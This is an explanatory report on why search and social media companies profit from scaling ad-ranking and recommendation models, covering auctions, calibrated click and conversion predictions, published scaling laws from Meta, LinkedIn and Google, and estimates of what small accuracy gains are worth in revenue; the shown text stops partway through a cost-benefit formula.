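# Economic incentives to scale AI models in search engines and recommender systems, and their effect on AI development

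## How do search engines and recommender systems earn money from predictions?

Search engines and recommender systems are two of the largest commercial uses of artificial intelligence (AI). A search engine finds and ranks web pages that match a query. A recommender system chooses which posts, videos, products or ads to show each person, usually by predicting that person's reaction. Google runs the dominant search engine, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs some of the largest recommender systems. Most people use these products for free, and advertisers pay for them. A company that predicts more accurately who will click, watch or buy can charge more for its advertising, so it has a financial reason to build larger AI models even if it has no interest in chatbots.

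### What happens when someone opens a feed

When a person opens Instagram, Meta has millions of photos and short videos it could show, too many for any model to examine each one carefully while the screen loads. Meta therefore chooses among them in stages, starting with a rough one that takes little compute.

Engineers call the rough stage retrieval. *SilverTorch* (2026) reports that Meta's retrieval system for ordinary posts and videos cuts millions of items to thousands in less than 100 milliseconds. The system turns the person's interests into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for items with similar embeddings. It drops anything that is in the wrong language or breaks the content rules. Then, for each remaining item, it estimates how likely the person is to like, share or comment on it, and combines those estimates into a single score.

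Ads have their own retrieval stage, which at Meta narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). This stage handles about a thousand times as many ads as the later stages do, so Meta can use only a little computation on each.

A ranking model then scores the remaining candidates so that the system can put them in order. This model is larger than those used earlier and does more computation for each candidate. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for ads. The ranking model takes in facts about the person (including a dated list of past actions), facts about the ad and the advertiser, any history between the person and the ad or advertiser, and the context, such as the time and the device. For each ad, it produces several probabilities, including the chance of a click and the chance of a conversion (an action the advertiser wants that follows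 an ad, such as a purchase or a sign-up). An auction then uses these probabilities to decide which ads appear.

Whether the person buys the running shoes in the ad or scrolls past, Meta learns the outcome its model had tried to predict and can use it as training data. An ad that led to a click counts as a 1 and an ad that did not counts as a 0, and training adjusts the model to bring its probabilities closer to what people did. Nobody has to pay staff to label these examples. Xiong and colleagues normally trained each of their experimental models on 30 billion of them. Most examples record no response, because clicks and conversions are very sparse among the billions of interactions between users and ads that Meta counts every day. The data is also incomplete, since nobody finds out how the person would have reacted to the thousands of ads that never appeared.

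### What happens when someone searches

A search engine starts with more information about what a person wants, because the person has typed it in. The search engine retrieves matching pages from its index, a stored catalogue of the web, and ranks them. Meanwhile, Google's advertising system finds every ad whose keywords match the search, then discards those that cannot run, such as ads aimed at another country. It gives each remaining ad an Ad Rank, and only ads that rank high enough may appear.

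Google runs this auction for every search, with separate auctions for different places on the page. Ad Rank depends on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the person's location and device, the time, and the other results on the page. An advertiser with a more relevant ad can get a higher position than a rival who bids more, and pay less.

Search engines also use data from their users to improve. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its later ruling on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), treats user data as part of the reason the monopoly lasted. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and carriers to make its search engine the default, and those deals kept rivals from gathering the queries and associated data they needed to compete.

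### From a probability to a price

An advertiser usually cares about sales, and what the company has to sell is space on a screen. The prediction converts one into the other:

expected value of one showing = advertiser's bid × predicted probability of the action

Meta's *Bidding Overview*, a guide for advertisers' software, calls the output of this kind of calculation an "effective bid" and advises advertisers to bid the most that the result they want is worth to them. For example, two shops might compete for one place in a feed, with shop A bidding $20 per purchase and shop B bidding $12.

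| | Bid per purchase | Predicted probability of a purchase | Expected value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | $20 | 0.5% | 10 cents |
| Shop B | $12 | 1% | 12 cents |
| Shop A, if the model overestimates | $20 | 0.7% | 14 cents |

Shop B wins with the lower bid, because its ad is twice as likely to produce a sale. (Real auctions weigh other things too. Instagram also counts a quality score, which draws on how often people hide an ad and on faults such as sensationalized language.)

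Now suppose the model gives shop A a probability of 0.7%, when the true figure is still 0.5%. Shop A's ad then goes on top. Over a million showings, it brings in 5,000 purchases, which shop A values at $100,000. Shop B's ad would have brought in 10,000 purchases, worth $120,000 to shop B. The error of 0.2 percentage points therefore loses $20,000 of value, and users see an ad that interests them less.

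Who bears the loss depends on how the company bills. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* describes an arrangement in which the advertiser bids on an action but pays for each showing. In a simplified version where the winner pays what the runner-up's showing was worth, correct predictions lead shop B to pay 10 cents a showing, or $10 per purchase, which is less than its bid. With the mistaken prediction, shop A pays 12 cents a showing and needs 200 showings to make a sale, so each purchase costs it $24, more than the $20 it was willing to pay. Meta takes in 2 cents more per showing at first, but a shop that tracks its sales will soon cut its bids or spend the money elsewhere, and then Meta loses money too. Where the advertiser pays per click, as in Google's search auction, the company loses revenue sooner, because an ad that wins the top place on an inflated prediction and then gets few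 clicks brings in little money.

The size of a prediction therefore matters as well as the order. If the model doubled every probability, the same ads would win, but every price per showing in this simplified auction would double. The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the ads given a 1% chance of a purchase leads to one. Meta uses these probabilities both to rank ads and to set prices, according to Xiong and colleagues. Their ranking model serves trillions of requests a day, so even tiny errors are expensive.

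Ordinary posts have no bid attached. They earn money indirectly, by keeping people in the app long enough to see more ads.

### Making the models larger

Companies can reduce prediction errors by scaling a model, which means making it larger, training it on more data, or using more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and engineers often count it in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's error falls as compute, data or size grows. Managers can use it to estimate the improvement before they pay for the chips, which makes the spending less of a gamble. Xiong and colleagues report a scaling law for Meta's ads.

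Companies also run A/B tests, because a model with lower error in the laboratory does not always increase revenue. They give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the outcomes. If the group with the larger model buys more than chance would explain, the model caused the increase. Few other industries can measure the return on a piece of research so directly.

Companies record much of the cost of scaling as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centers and chips.

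Besides cost, each of these products is constrained by a latency budget, the time within which the system must return a result. A chatbot can take several seconds to reply, but an ad has to arrive in well under one, as Meta (2026) pointed out when it introduced its Adaptive Ranking Model, a much larger model for ranking live ads on Instagram. Meta added that just buying more hardware would be "economically unsustainable", so its engineers looked for ways to reduce computation. The new model processes a person's history once per request and uses the result for every candidate ad, whereas older models reprocessed the history for each ad.

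Another approach moves the heavy computation out of the request. Xiong and colleagues describe a large model that runs in the background, mainly after someone has made a purchase or taken another valuable action. It condenses a long user history into a short summary, which the live ranking model looks up. The background model uses more than 45 times as much compute on the history as the live model, and the team measured no change in the ranking model's slowest response times.

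### Three different uses of large models

In news about search and advertising, "AI" can refer to quite different things, and people often use evidence about one to support claims about another.

Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model can hold around a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Meta describes it as being on the scale of a large language model. It takes in information about a person and an ad and outputs probabilities rather than text. So does Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), despite its name. Meta trains GEM on thousands of chips and keeps retraining it on new reactions. Hundreds of smaller ranking models learn from GEM's outputs, and these smaller models serve users. Better models of this kind improve the probability estimates used in the bid-times-probability formula.

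A language model can also supply inputs, called features, to a ranking model. Traditional ranking models rely mainly on an ad's ID number and how people have reacted to that ad before, so they have very little information about a new ad. Xiong and colleagues used versions of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, to turn the content of items into embeddings, which the ranking model uses alongside the IDs. It can then treat a new ad for trail shoes much like older ads for trail shoes. The system can compute these embeddings in advance, so the language model doesn't have to run while the user waits. Revenue still depends on the ranking model's probabilities, but general advances in language models can improve the ads business by providing better inputs.

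Finally, a language model can write the answer itself. It does this by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short word or piece of a word. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, in which a custom version of its Gemini model summarizes the search results at the top of the page for some queries. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google shows an overview only when it judges that one would add something to the page. Google has since added AI Mode, where people ask longer questions. The language model does roughly what it does in a chatbot, and it earns money much less directly because no advertiser has bid on the summary. The summary earns Google money if it brings people back to search more often or leaves them willing to click on ads, but it could also satisfy them so well that they click on nothing.

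None of these has to be a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. An excellent ad ranker cannot write code or hold a conversation. So revenue from better ad ranking does not automatically go toward general AI, even if the same company builds both and they compete for the same chips.

Two claims about AI development are easy to accept together but need separate tests. The first is that commercial value inside existing products drives investment in scaling. This could be wrong even if the gains from larger ranking models are real. Companies might be buying most of their chips for products that do not yet make money, or because their rivals are buying chips. The second claim is that a clear payoff makes an AI race harder to slow. In an AI race, developers move faster or take less care because they fear that rivals will gain if they do not. A company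 that can measure what a larger model earns can also measure what a pause would cost, and it has the money to fight one. It is much less clear whether that would make it resist limits on frontier models, as opposed to limits on its ads.

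## Do larger models make better recommendations?

Larger models make better recommendations today, but for years extra size helped very little. By 2021 companies had built recommenders with trillions of parameters, though most of those parameters only stored facts about individual users and items. Extra size helped more once engineers used it for computation over people's histories.

### Why size used to buy so little

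An older recommender has two main parts. One is a set of tables with a row of numbers (an embedding) for each user, post, ad or advertiser. The other is a small neural network that combines the relevant rows into a prediction. The tables hold more than 90% of the parameters, according to *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (Ardalani, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

Engineers usually made recommenders larger by enlarging their embedding tables, which store rows of numbers representing IDs. Facebook's models grew twentyfold in parameters between 2019 and 2021, while their training data grew only 2.4 times. A longer table lets an ID have its own row instead of sharing one with unrelated IDs, and a wider row holds more numbers about it. But the same small network still combines the rows, so a bigger table can store more detail about a running shoe without making the model better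 at inferring that someone who has just entered a marathon might want it.

Hardware made this problem worse because, as *Wukong* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2024) pointed out, new AI chips mostly bring faster arithmetic, which doesn't speed up table lookups. The alternative to larger tables was a larger network, but existing designs either became unstable in training or soon stopped improving. A deeper network also takes longer to run, and it has to score every candidate ad within the latency limit.

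Ardalani and colleagues, who worked at Meta, measured how bad the problem was. They trained click-prediction models across a thousandfold range of sizes and a 100,000-fold range of compute, and fitted the error with a power law plus a constant:

error = a × resource^(−b) + c

The resource can be parameters, training data or compute. As it grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches c, which no amount of the resource can reduce. Production-sized models had already reached the flat part of the curve for parameters, and the team concluded that scaling them was "out of steam". Adding data or compute still reduced the error. With the exponents they measured, each tenfold increase in compute removed roughly a quarter of the remaining gap between the model's error and c. They recommended collecting more data until somebody found a better architecture.

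### Reading a history as a sequence

Older models mostly received a person's past activity as counts and categories that engineers had prepared, such as how many sports ads the person clicked last month. Counts lose the order of events. Someone who looked at tents, then at sleeping bags, and then bought hiking boots is probably planning a trip, but a count of three outdoor products doesn't show that.

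A sequence model takes in the dated list of actions itself and learns to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. Engineers can build it from a transformer, the network design behind large language models, which calculates how much weight to give each past action in each prediction. A larger transformer can learn more complicated patterns from a longer list, so extra compute can improve its predictions.

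Meta's best-known paper on scaling recommenders is *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., 2024). It introduced HSTU, a transformer-like design for long user histories. HSTU's quality kept rising with training compute as the team added layers, widened the embeddings and lengthened the histories. According to *FuXi-α* (2025), the HSTU paper also found that older recommenders gain less from additional compute than models like HSTU.

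Zhang and colleagues, also at Meta, instead redesigned the network that combines features. Their model, Wukong, stacks layers that compare embeddings. The first layer captures combinations of two features, such as a person's age and the type of ad, and each added layer doubles the number of features that a combination can include. On an internal dataset of 146 billion examples, Wukong kept improving across a hundredfold range of compute, past 100 billion operations per example, where earlier designs fell short.

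A third result, in *Scaling Law of Large Sequential Recommendation Models* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023), comes from public movie ratings and Amazon reviews rather than a company's private data. The models received only sequences of item IDs and ranged from about 98,000 to 800 million parameters. Error fell along a smooth curve as the models grew, and the team correctly predicted the largest model's error from models less than a hundredth of its size. Larger models also did better on harder tasks, such as recommending to new users with little history. Each dataset holds only about 20 million interactions, so the results can't show how larger models would affect a business.

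### What ten times the compute buys

The fullest account of what size is worth inside an advertising business comes from Xiong and colleagues. They measure prediction error with normalized entropy (NE):

NE = average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] ÷ −[r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

Here y is 1 if the person clicked or converted and 0 if not, p is the probability the model predicted, and r is the average click or conversion rate across all examples. The first part is large when the model is confident and wrong. The second part is the error of a model that always predicts r, so that model has an NE of 1, while a perfect model has an NE of 0.

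No model gets near an NE of 0, because people are only partly predictable. Suppose half of all users convert 0.5% of the time and the other half 1.5%. A model that gives every user exactly the right probability still has an NE of about 0.976, only 2.4% better than predicting 1% for everyone. Small reductions in NE can therefore be a sizable share of the possible improvement. Xiong and colleagues consider a reduction of 0.02% statistically significant and large enough to affect revenue measurably.

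The team trained its experimental models on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, normally with the same amount of data for each. They varied the number of layers (depth), the size of the embedding for each action (width) and the number of past actions (history length), and left the rest of the model alone. The results fitted a simple law:

change in NE = −α × log₁₀(compute) + β

Because of the logarithm, NE falls by the same amount, the slope α, with each tenfold increase in compute, while β depends on the starting point. If α is 0.1, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 lowers NE by 0.1%, and so does going from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. But the first step takes 9 extra units, the second 90 and the third 900, so the return on each additional chip falls steeply, though the company can forecast the decline. Whether the third step is worth the money depends on how much revenue the improvement applies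 to, which for Meta is a lot.

Xiong and colleagues call this a power law, like those for language models, but it is actually logarithmic. The two curves are almost identical while the changes in error are small, but they diverge at much larger scales. On the logarithmic line, prediction error would keep falling forever, which is impossible. The curve that Ardalani and colleagues fitted does flatten. The logarithmic line is therefore good evidence about the range that Meta tested, but weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

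The table gives the percentage reduction in NE for each tenfold increase in the compute spent on people's histories. This slope differs between the live ranking model and the large background model that prepares summaries of those histories.

| | Depth | Width | History length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ranking model | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.238 |
| Background model | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.094 |

In the live model, lengthening the history is by far the most effective way to scale. In the background model, the slopes Xiong and colleagues report for the three ways of scaling are nearly equal, with width slightly ahead. These slopes don't support their general description of history length as the best way to scale and width as the least productive. They plausibly explain that longer histories help less in the background model because it runs before the candidate ads are known. It therefore has to summarize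 the history for general use, while the live model can pick out the actions relevant to a particular ad.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on the model's shape. Of four shapes the team compared, the one with 2 layers and a width of 1,024 used the most compute but lowered NE by only 0.08%. A model with 8 layers and a width of 256 used almost 40% less compute and lowered NE by 0.17%. Another with 8 layers but a width of only 128 lowered it by 0.10%, apparently because the embeddings were too small to hold the information the extra layers produced.

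Among histories of 1,000 actions, an even mix of ad views and conversions worked best. NE was 0.15% worse with views alone and 0.105% worse with conversions alone. Conversions are better evidence of what a person wants, but they are so rare that a list of 1,000 may include old ones that reflect interests the person has since lost.

### What language models add to ranking

Adding layers helped the background model more once it had information about the content of the ads and posts. With IDs alone, going from 1 layer to 4 lowered NE by 0.07 percentage points. When the model also had embeddings from fine-tuned LLaMA models and other models that process text and images, the same increase in layers lowered NE by 0.118 points.

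Such content features help with scaling, but Xiong and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the features are a "prerequisite" for doing it effectively. Without them, extra layers still produced a gain of 0.07 points, more than three times the paper's own threshold for a significant improvement, and Zhang, Hou and colleagues found a scaling law using IDs alone. The embeddings increased the gain from the extra layers by about 70%. This gives an advertising company a good reason to want better language models, since they can raise the return on making its recommendation models larger.

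The benefit of a larger language model depends on how its information reaches the ranking model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues at Michigan State University and Snap studied recommenders that compress a language model's description of each item into a short code (*Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View*, 2026). Enlarging the language model from 77 million parameters to 11 billion brought almost no improvement. They also tested recommenders with up to 3.1 billion parameters, but the gains stopped at about 13 million. They think the code is too short to carry what the language model extracted.

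Recommenders that read each item's text directly kept improving with size and ended up as much as 20% ahead of those that leveled off. Lack of data can't be the whole explanation for the leveling off, because both kinds of recommender used the same three small sets of Amazon reviews. One would expect a large model to run out of things to learn from so little data, yet the text-based ones kept improving.

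### Getting a large model past the latency budget

Meta's best sequence model is too slow for live ranking, which has time for only a few layers and about 400 past events of each type. Meta therefore runs it in the background, where it can process thousands of events, and passes its summary to the live model as a list of 2,048 numbers.

Only part of the background model's improvement reaches the live model. The summary may be out of date by the time the live model uses it, it isn't specific to any ad, and the smaller live model can't use everything in it. Xiong and colleagues write that such arrangements typically keep 25% to 30% of the gain; theirs kept about half. A background model with 3 layers and 1,000 past events lowered its own NE by 0.14% and the live model's by 0.07%. Another with 6 layers, 460 events and about the same compute lowered its own by 0.13% and the live model's by 0.07%.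 For a given amount of compute, the team could therefore trade layers for history without reducing the live model's improvement.

With a slope of about 0.1 and half the gain carried over, using ten times as much compute in the background model would lower the live model's NE by roughly 0.05%. Doubling the compute would lower it by about 0.015%, which is less than the 0.02% that Meta counts as significant. A company in this position has reason to scale in large jumps, because the effect of a small one may be too small to measure.

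Meta then deployed the system. In A/B tests, the background model and a new, compact sequence model in live ranking together lowered NE in its main ads ranking model by about 0.25%. Conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels rose by 4.3%. The change in conversions can be so much larger because NE is an average over every prediction, most of them about ads that nobody responds to, while conversions depend on which few ads win the auction.

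The 4.3% can't all be attributed to size, because Meta introduced a new design for the live model at the same time. The slopes, which come from more controlled experiments, suggest that scaling the background model contributed only part of the improvement.

### Results with real users

Meta has reported gains of similar size from its other large ads models. It published results in 2025 for GEM, which hundreds of smaller ranking models learn from, and in 2026 for the Adaptive Ranking Model, which serves live ads on Instagram. In August 2026 it added a cumulative figure for its sequence models and other modeling changes.

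| System | Reported gain | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5% more conversions | Instagram, second quarter of 2025 |
| GEM | 3% more conversions | Facebook Feed, second quarter of 2025 |
| Adaptive Ranking Model | 3% more conversions, 5% higher click-through rate | "Targeted users" on Instagram, since late 2025 |
| LLaTTE | 4.3% more conversions | Facebook Feed and Reels |
| Sequence models and other changes | 6% more conversions | Instagram, cumulative |
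| Sequence models and other changes | 3% more conversions, 3.5% more ad clicks | Facebook, cumulative |

These gains can't be added together, because the sequence models are part of GEM and the tests may have had different baselines. The Adaptive Ranking Model also varies the size of the model used for each request, so a gain among "targeted users" may not apply to everyone on Instagram. The Facebook figures are hard to reconcile, because the 4.3% from one system is more than the 3% that Meta later gave for several changes combined. The two figures may cover different parts of the app or different periods.

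In the August post, Meta also wrote that its scaling law "shows no signs of saturation". This is useful evidence that Meta had not reached the point where further scaling brings little improvement, but it doesn't show where that point is. Meta also has an interest in telling advertisers and investors that its models will keep getting better.

Better designs have so far made scaling more attractive. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta changed GEM's architecture, which doubled the benefit from adding a given amount of data and compute. Meta could have used this improvement to get the same performance for less money, but it wrote that the change would let it keep increasing GEM's training capacity at an attractive return.

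The strongest result from outside Meta comes from LinkedIn. In *TransX Technical Report*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report replacing an HSTU-style production model with one that used about five times as much compute per request. Click-through rate rose by 6.02% and conversions by 4.45% in a test that gave each version about a fifth of eligible traffic, and the gains lasted through a five-week follow-up. LinkedIn paid no more to serve the larger model because it moved most of the processing of users' histories out of the live request, much as Meta had done.

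TransX had a new design as well as more compute. To partly separate their effects, LinkedIn's team enlarged the older design until it used roughly the same compute per request. The two models then came within 0.001 of each other in AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. This suggests that much of the accuracy came from the compute, and that the new design mainly helped by making the compute affordable, since it handled about four times as many requests per chip. However, adding layers to the part that processes the history brought much smaller gains after about the fourth.

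Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company, stayed within the latency budget by training a small model to imitate a large one. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Scaling Laws of CTR Model for Online Performance Improvement* that the small model raised click-through rate by 2.81% and revenue per thousand ad showings by 1.69%. They also published their code, which is unusual in this field.

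Google's result is the cleanest test of size, and it is much less impressive. *Chain Dimension Scaling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1-layer and 6-layer versions of the ranking model for a Google short-video service. The larger version had 568 million parameters instead of 316 million, trained 23% more slowly, and improved AUC by 0.0011. Lai and colleagues note that researchers regard an AUC increase of 0.001 as significant, but engagement rose by only 0.05%. That could easily be chance, since similar tests by the same team had margins of error of about 0.1 percentage points.

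A model with only 3 layers did about as well when it ran them twice, which gives 6 steps of computation without adding parameters. AUC improved by 0.0010 and engagement by 0.11%. Extra computation seems to have mattered more than extra parameters, as it had for Ardalani and colleagues.

The contrast with Meta and LinkedIn probably comes partly from what each company measured. At LinkedIn, click-through rate rose by 6%, but daily users rose by only 0.26% and feed views by 0.08%. A better model can change which ad or post someone clicks on without much increasing their time in the app. That is enough for advertising, but ordinary videos earn money only when people use the app more, and model size seems to have little effect on that.

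Outsiders can't check most of these results. Nearly all the tests with real users come from companies writing about their own products, and they compare the new model with a private baseline. A 4% gain over an excellent system would be remarkable, but a company with a neglected system might have got the same gain for less money. Xu and colleagues describe their baseline in some detail but withhold absolute costs, so readers can't work out whether the larger model's gains covered the cost of training it. Companies also have little reason to publish when a larger model fails, so the published gains are probably bigger than typical ones. Larger models can still improve recommendations, as randomized tests at several companies and results on public datasets show, but any single percentage is a poor guide to what the next company, or the next tenfold increase in scale, would gain.

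### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A company can use a scaling law to estimate how additional compute would affect its existing model. Engineers also propose new features, layers and training methods, sometimes hundreds of them, and testing each in a full-sized training run would be very expensive. Meta tests many ideas on smaller models first, and more than half of its experiments use lightweight versions of GEM.

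Small tests can lead engineers to reject changes that would improve a full-scale recommender. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a movie recommender built on Llama. Adding each film's genre made the recommender worse when it was trained on a tenth of the data but better when it was trained on all of it. With Qwen, another family of language models, the same change made the full-scale recommender worse.

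Their solution is to run several small tests and look at the trend. They found that almost every version of a recommender follows the same kind of curve,

error = k × (model size)^a × (amount of data)^b

and that a change to the model alters k, a and b but leaves the form of the equation intact. They call this feature-invariant scaling. To judge a proposal, they train the changed model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full size, with the data reduced to match. They fit the curve to the five results and calculate the probability that the full-sized version would beat the current model by at least 1%. If that probability is above 90%, the proposal goes forward.

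The method saves compute by shrinking the model and the data together. A half-sized model on half the data needs a quarter of the compute, and the five runs together use about 55% of the compute of one full run. If a company then trains the winners at full size, each uses 155% in total, so the method saves compute only if fewer than 45% of proposals pass. The team tested it on more than 40 changes to Wukong, HSTU and recommenders built on language models. It reliably separated helpful changes from harmful ones and found several that improved HSTU's best results on a public set of movie ratings. It failed in one extreme case, a very small Qwen model that probably couldn't handle the longer input.

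This makes research on ranking models less risky, but it doesn't remove the risk from a much larger investment. The method predicts the error of a model twice the size of the largest test run, trained on twice the data. It is little use for predicting the error of a model a hundred times larger, and its equation sets no lower limit on error, so it wouldn't show where the curve starts to flatten. The tests also used public data, and although the paper's title includes "A/B", the method predicts error on stored examples, not the behavior of live users. Google's six-layer model also had lower error, but its users hardly behaved any differently.

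## How much is a small improvement in ranking worth?

The same percentage improvement earns more money for a company with more revenue, but designing and training a better model costs about the same at any company. Improvements of 1% or less can therefore pay for large computing projects at Meta that a small shopping site could not justify.

### What 1% is worth to Meta

Meta earned $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). At that rate it would earn about $252 billion a year, and a 1% increase would be worth about $2.5 billion. For a company with $1 billion of annual ad revenue, the same increase would be worth $10 million. If a better model costs $50 million to develop and train and raises ad revenue by 1%, Meta recovers the cost in about a week, while the smaller company needs five years.

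Multiplying one quarter's ad revenue by four gives only a rough annual estimate, because advertisers spend more before Christmas, but it would have worked well enough for 2025. Meta's ad revenue in the third quarter of that year was $50.08 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Four times that is about $200 billion, close to the full-year total of $196.2 billion in PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* (2026).

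A larger company can also detect smaller gains. Suppose 1% of the people who see an ad buy something, and a new model raises that to 1.01%. An A/B test needs roughly 16 million showings in each group to detect the difference reliably. Meta can collect that many very quickly, while a small site might need months.

Meta's ad revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier. Meta showed 10% more ads at an average price 14% higher, which together account for the increase, apart from rounding. Better ranking of posts can raise the number of ads shown, and better ranking of ads can raise their price.

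Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, gave examples of both in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). Changes to ranking and other parts of the product had raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7%, and Li said this had produced the largest quarterly revenue impact from Facebook product launches in two years. Average ad prices rose 6% that quarter, which Li attributed to stronger demand from advertisers, mostly because the ads were working better. Moving ads to the people and moments where they are most welcome also depends on prediction, and Li said it had earned Facebook nearly four times as much as showing more ads had.

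Still, larger models can't account for all of the 26%. Meta had 3% more daily users than a year before, and during 2026 it was extending ads to more of WhatsApp and Threads, which increases the number of ads shown even if the ranking stays the same. Meta said AI had helped but, as EconoTimes noted, did not specify how much of the increase came from AI.

### From prediction error to dollars

LLaTTE, a two-stage system for ranking ads, lowered prediction error (NE) by about 0.25% and raised conversions by 4.3%. Xiong and colleagues, who built it, estimate that it is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in annual revenue. Papers rarely put a dollar value on a change in prediction error.

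If that means $200 million to $900 million, it is 0.1% to 0.5% of Meta's ad revenue in 2025. If revenue rises in proportion to the fall in NE, even a 0.02% reduction, the team's threshold for a measurable effect on revenue, is worth $16 million to $72 million a year, enough to pay for a team of engineers and a fair number of chips.

This is a rough estimate from a team describing its own work, and the paper doesn't explain how the team arrived at it. But it is surprisingly low. A 4.3% increase in all of Meta's ad revenue would be about $8.4 billion a year. The 4.3% applies only to Facebook Feed and Reels, whose revenue Meta doesn't publish separately. But 4.3% of their revenue would be less than $1 billion only if they earned less than about $23 billion a year, or 12% of Meta's total. That seems too low for the main screens of an app that more than 2 billion people use every day, so revenue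 probably rose by a much smaller percentage than conversions did.

### Why conversions can rise faster than revenue

Xiong and colleagues don't discuss this gap, but the way Meta sells ads suggests several reasons for it.

One is the auction. In the simplified auction described earlier, shop B values a showing at 12 cents and shop A values it at 10 cents, so shop B wins and pays 10 cents. Suppose a better model finds people who are twice as likely to buy from shop B. Each showing is now worth 24 cents to shop B, but if shop A still values it at 10 cents, shop B still pays 10 cents and Meta earns nothing extra. Meta's revenue rises only if the better model also makes the showing more valuable to the runner-up, or if shop B responds by buying more ads.

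Many advertisers also have fixed budgets. A shop that spends $1,000 a day and pays $10 per purchase gets 100 purchases. With 4.3% more conversions, it gets about 104 for the same $1,000. Meta benefits later, if the shop notices that its ads have become a better deal and raises its budget.

Some advertisers seem to respond this way. EconoTimes reports that, according to Meta, businesses following its AI assistant's recommendations had nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and increased their ad spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that didn't use them. This is fairly weak evidence, because businesses already planning to grow may be more likely to take advice about advertising. Still, the result fits Li's explanation for the rise in ad prices.

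Advertisers' budgets also make A/B tests harder to interpret. A test lasting a few weeks may understate the long-run gain in revenue because it ends before advertisers have adjusted their spending. A test can also overstate the gain if the ads shown to both groups of users are paid for from the same budgets. The new model can then use up money that advertisers would otherwise have spent on ads for the other group, and that part of the gain disappears when everyone gets the new model.

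Finally, some of the extra purchases would have happened anyway. If someone has already decided to buy a particular pair of running shoes, a model that accurately predicts purchases will score the ad for those shoes highly. The shop then pays to show the ad to someone who would have bought the shoes without it.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) estimated that at least 75% of clicks on Amazon's product recommendations would probably have occurred without them. The study looked for sudden jumps in visits to one product while demand for the product recommended beside it stayed the same. Suppose a tent gets 10,000 extra visitors, and 300 of them click through to a recommended sleeping bag that was no more popular than usual. The recommendation then caused clicks from about 3% of the extra visitors.

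The figure is old, and people on Amazon are usually shopping already. Someone looking at a friend's holiday photos is less likely to have found the same tent without an ad, so the share for Meta's ads may well be lower. But Meta sells a feature called incremental attribution, which tries to find purchases that an ad causes. Li said that the latest version produced 24% more of these purchases than Meta's standard method. This suggests that the standard method spends a good deal of advertisers' money on people who would have bought anyway. An advertiser that checks for this won't raise its bids in line with the conversions Meta reports.

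### What happens without recommendations

A whole recommender system is worth much more than any single improvement to it. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey of published results, cites a study in which sales fell by 17% during a week without recommendations. Over a longer period, the effect could be smaller if shoppers found other ways of browsing, or larger if they lost patience and left for good.

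Meta has also suggested that personalization matters to its revenue in Europe, where it offers a version of its apps with less personalized ads. Meta (2025) warned investors that its European revenue could fall significantly if the European Commission demanded further changes to this version. It gave no figure, and it had an interest in making regulation sound expensive.

Even a precise estimate of how much a company would lose by removing recommendations would be a poor guide to the value of improving them, because most of the benefit may come from fairly simple models. A sports shop that shows everybody the same products can gain a lot by using a small model to show running shoes to runners and tents to campers. A much larger model helps with harder predictions, such as which runner is about to replace a worn-out pair. Removing the whole system measures the value of the easy and hard predictions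 together, but a company deciding whether to buy more chips needs to know only how much the next improvement is worth.

The survey found little evidence on that question in 2019. Published field tests rarely compared similar algorithms, so it was hard to know whether the tiny accuracy gains in research papers made any money. Some large gains also had other explanations. One news site's clicks rose by 35% with a more sophisticated recommender, but the researchers had also changed the size and position of the box containing the recommendations. The recent tests at Meta and LinkedIn are much more useful, although they changed the model's design as well as its size.

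Large gains can also come from choosing a better method. *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) describes a field experiment by Feldman and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. They chose which products to display using a multinomial logit model, which economists have used for decades to model how people choose one option from a set. Their method earned 28% more revenue than the machine-learning system Alibaba was using. The model accounts for competition between products shown together, so adding a second, nearly identical tent may do little for sales. The result applies only to the displays in that experiment, not to Alibaba's whole business, but 28% is far more than any published gain from making a ranking model larger.

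### How much scaling is worth buying

A simple calculation shows how the best amount of scaling depends on a company's revenue. Suppose a company has annual ad revenue R and spends C a year on compute for ranking. Each tenfold increase in C raises revenue by a fraction k of R. This is the same logarithmic pattern that Xiong and colleagues found for prediction error, with the added assumption that revenue rises in step with accuracy. If C₀ is what the company spends now, then

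gain from scaling = R × k × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀) − C

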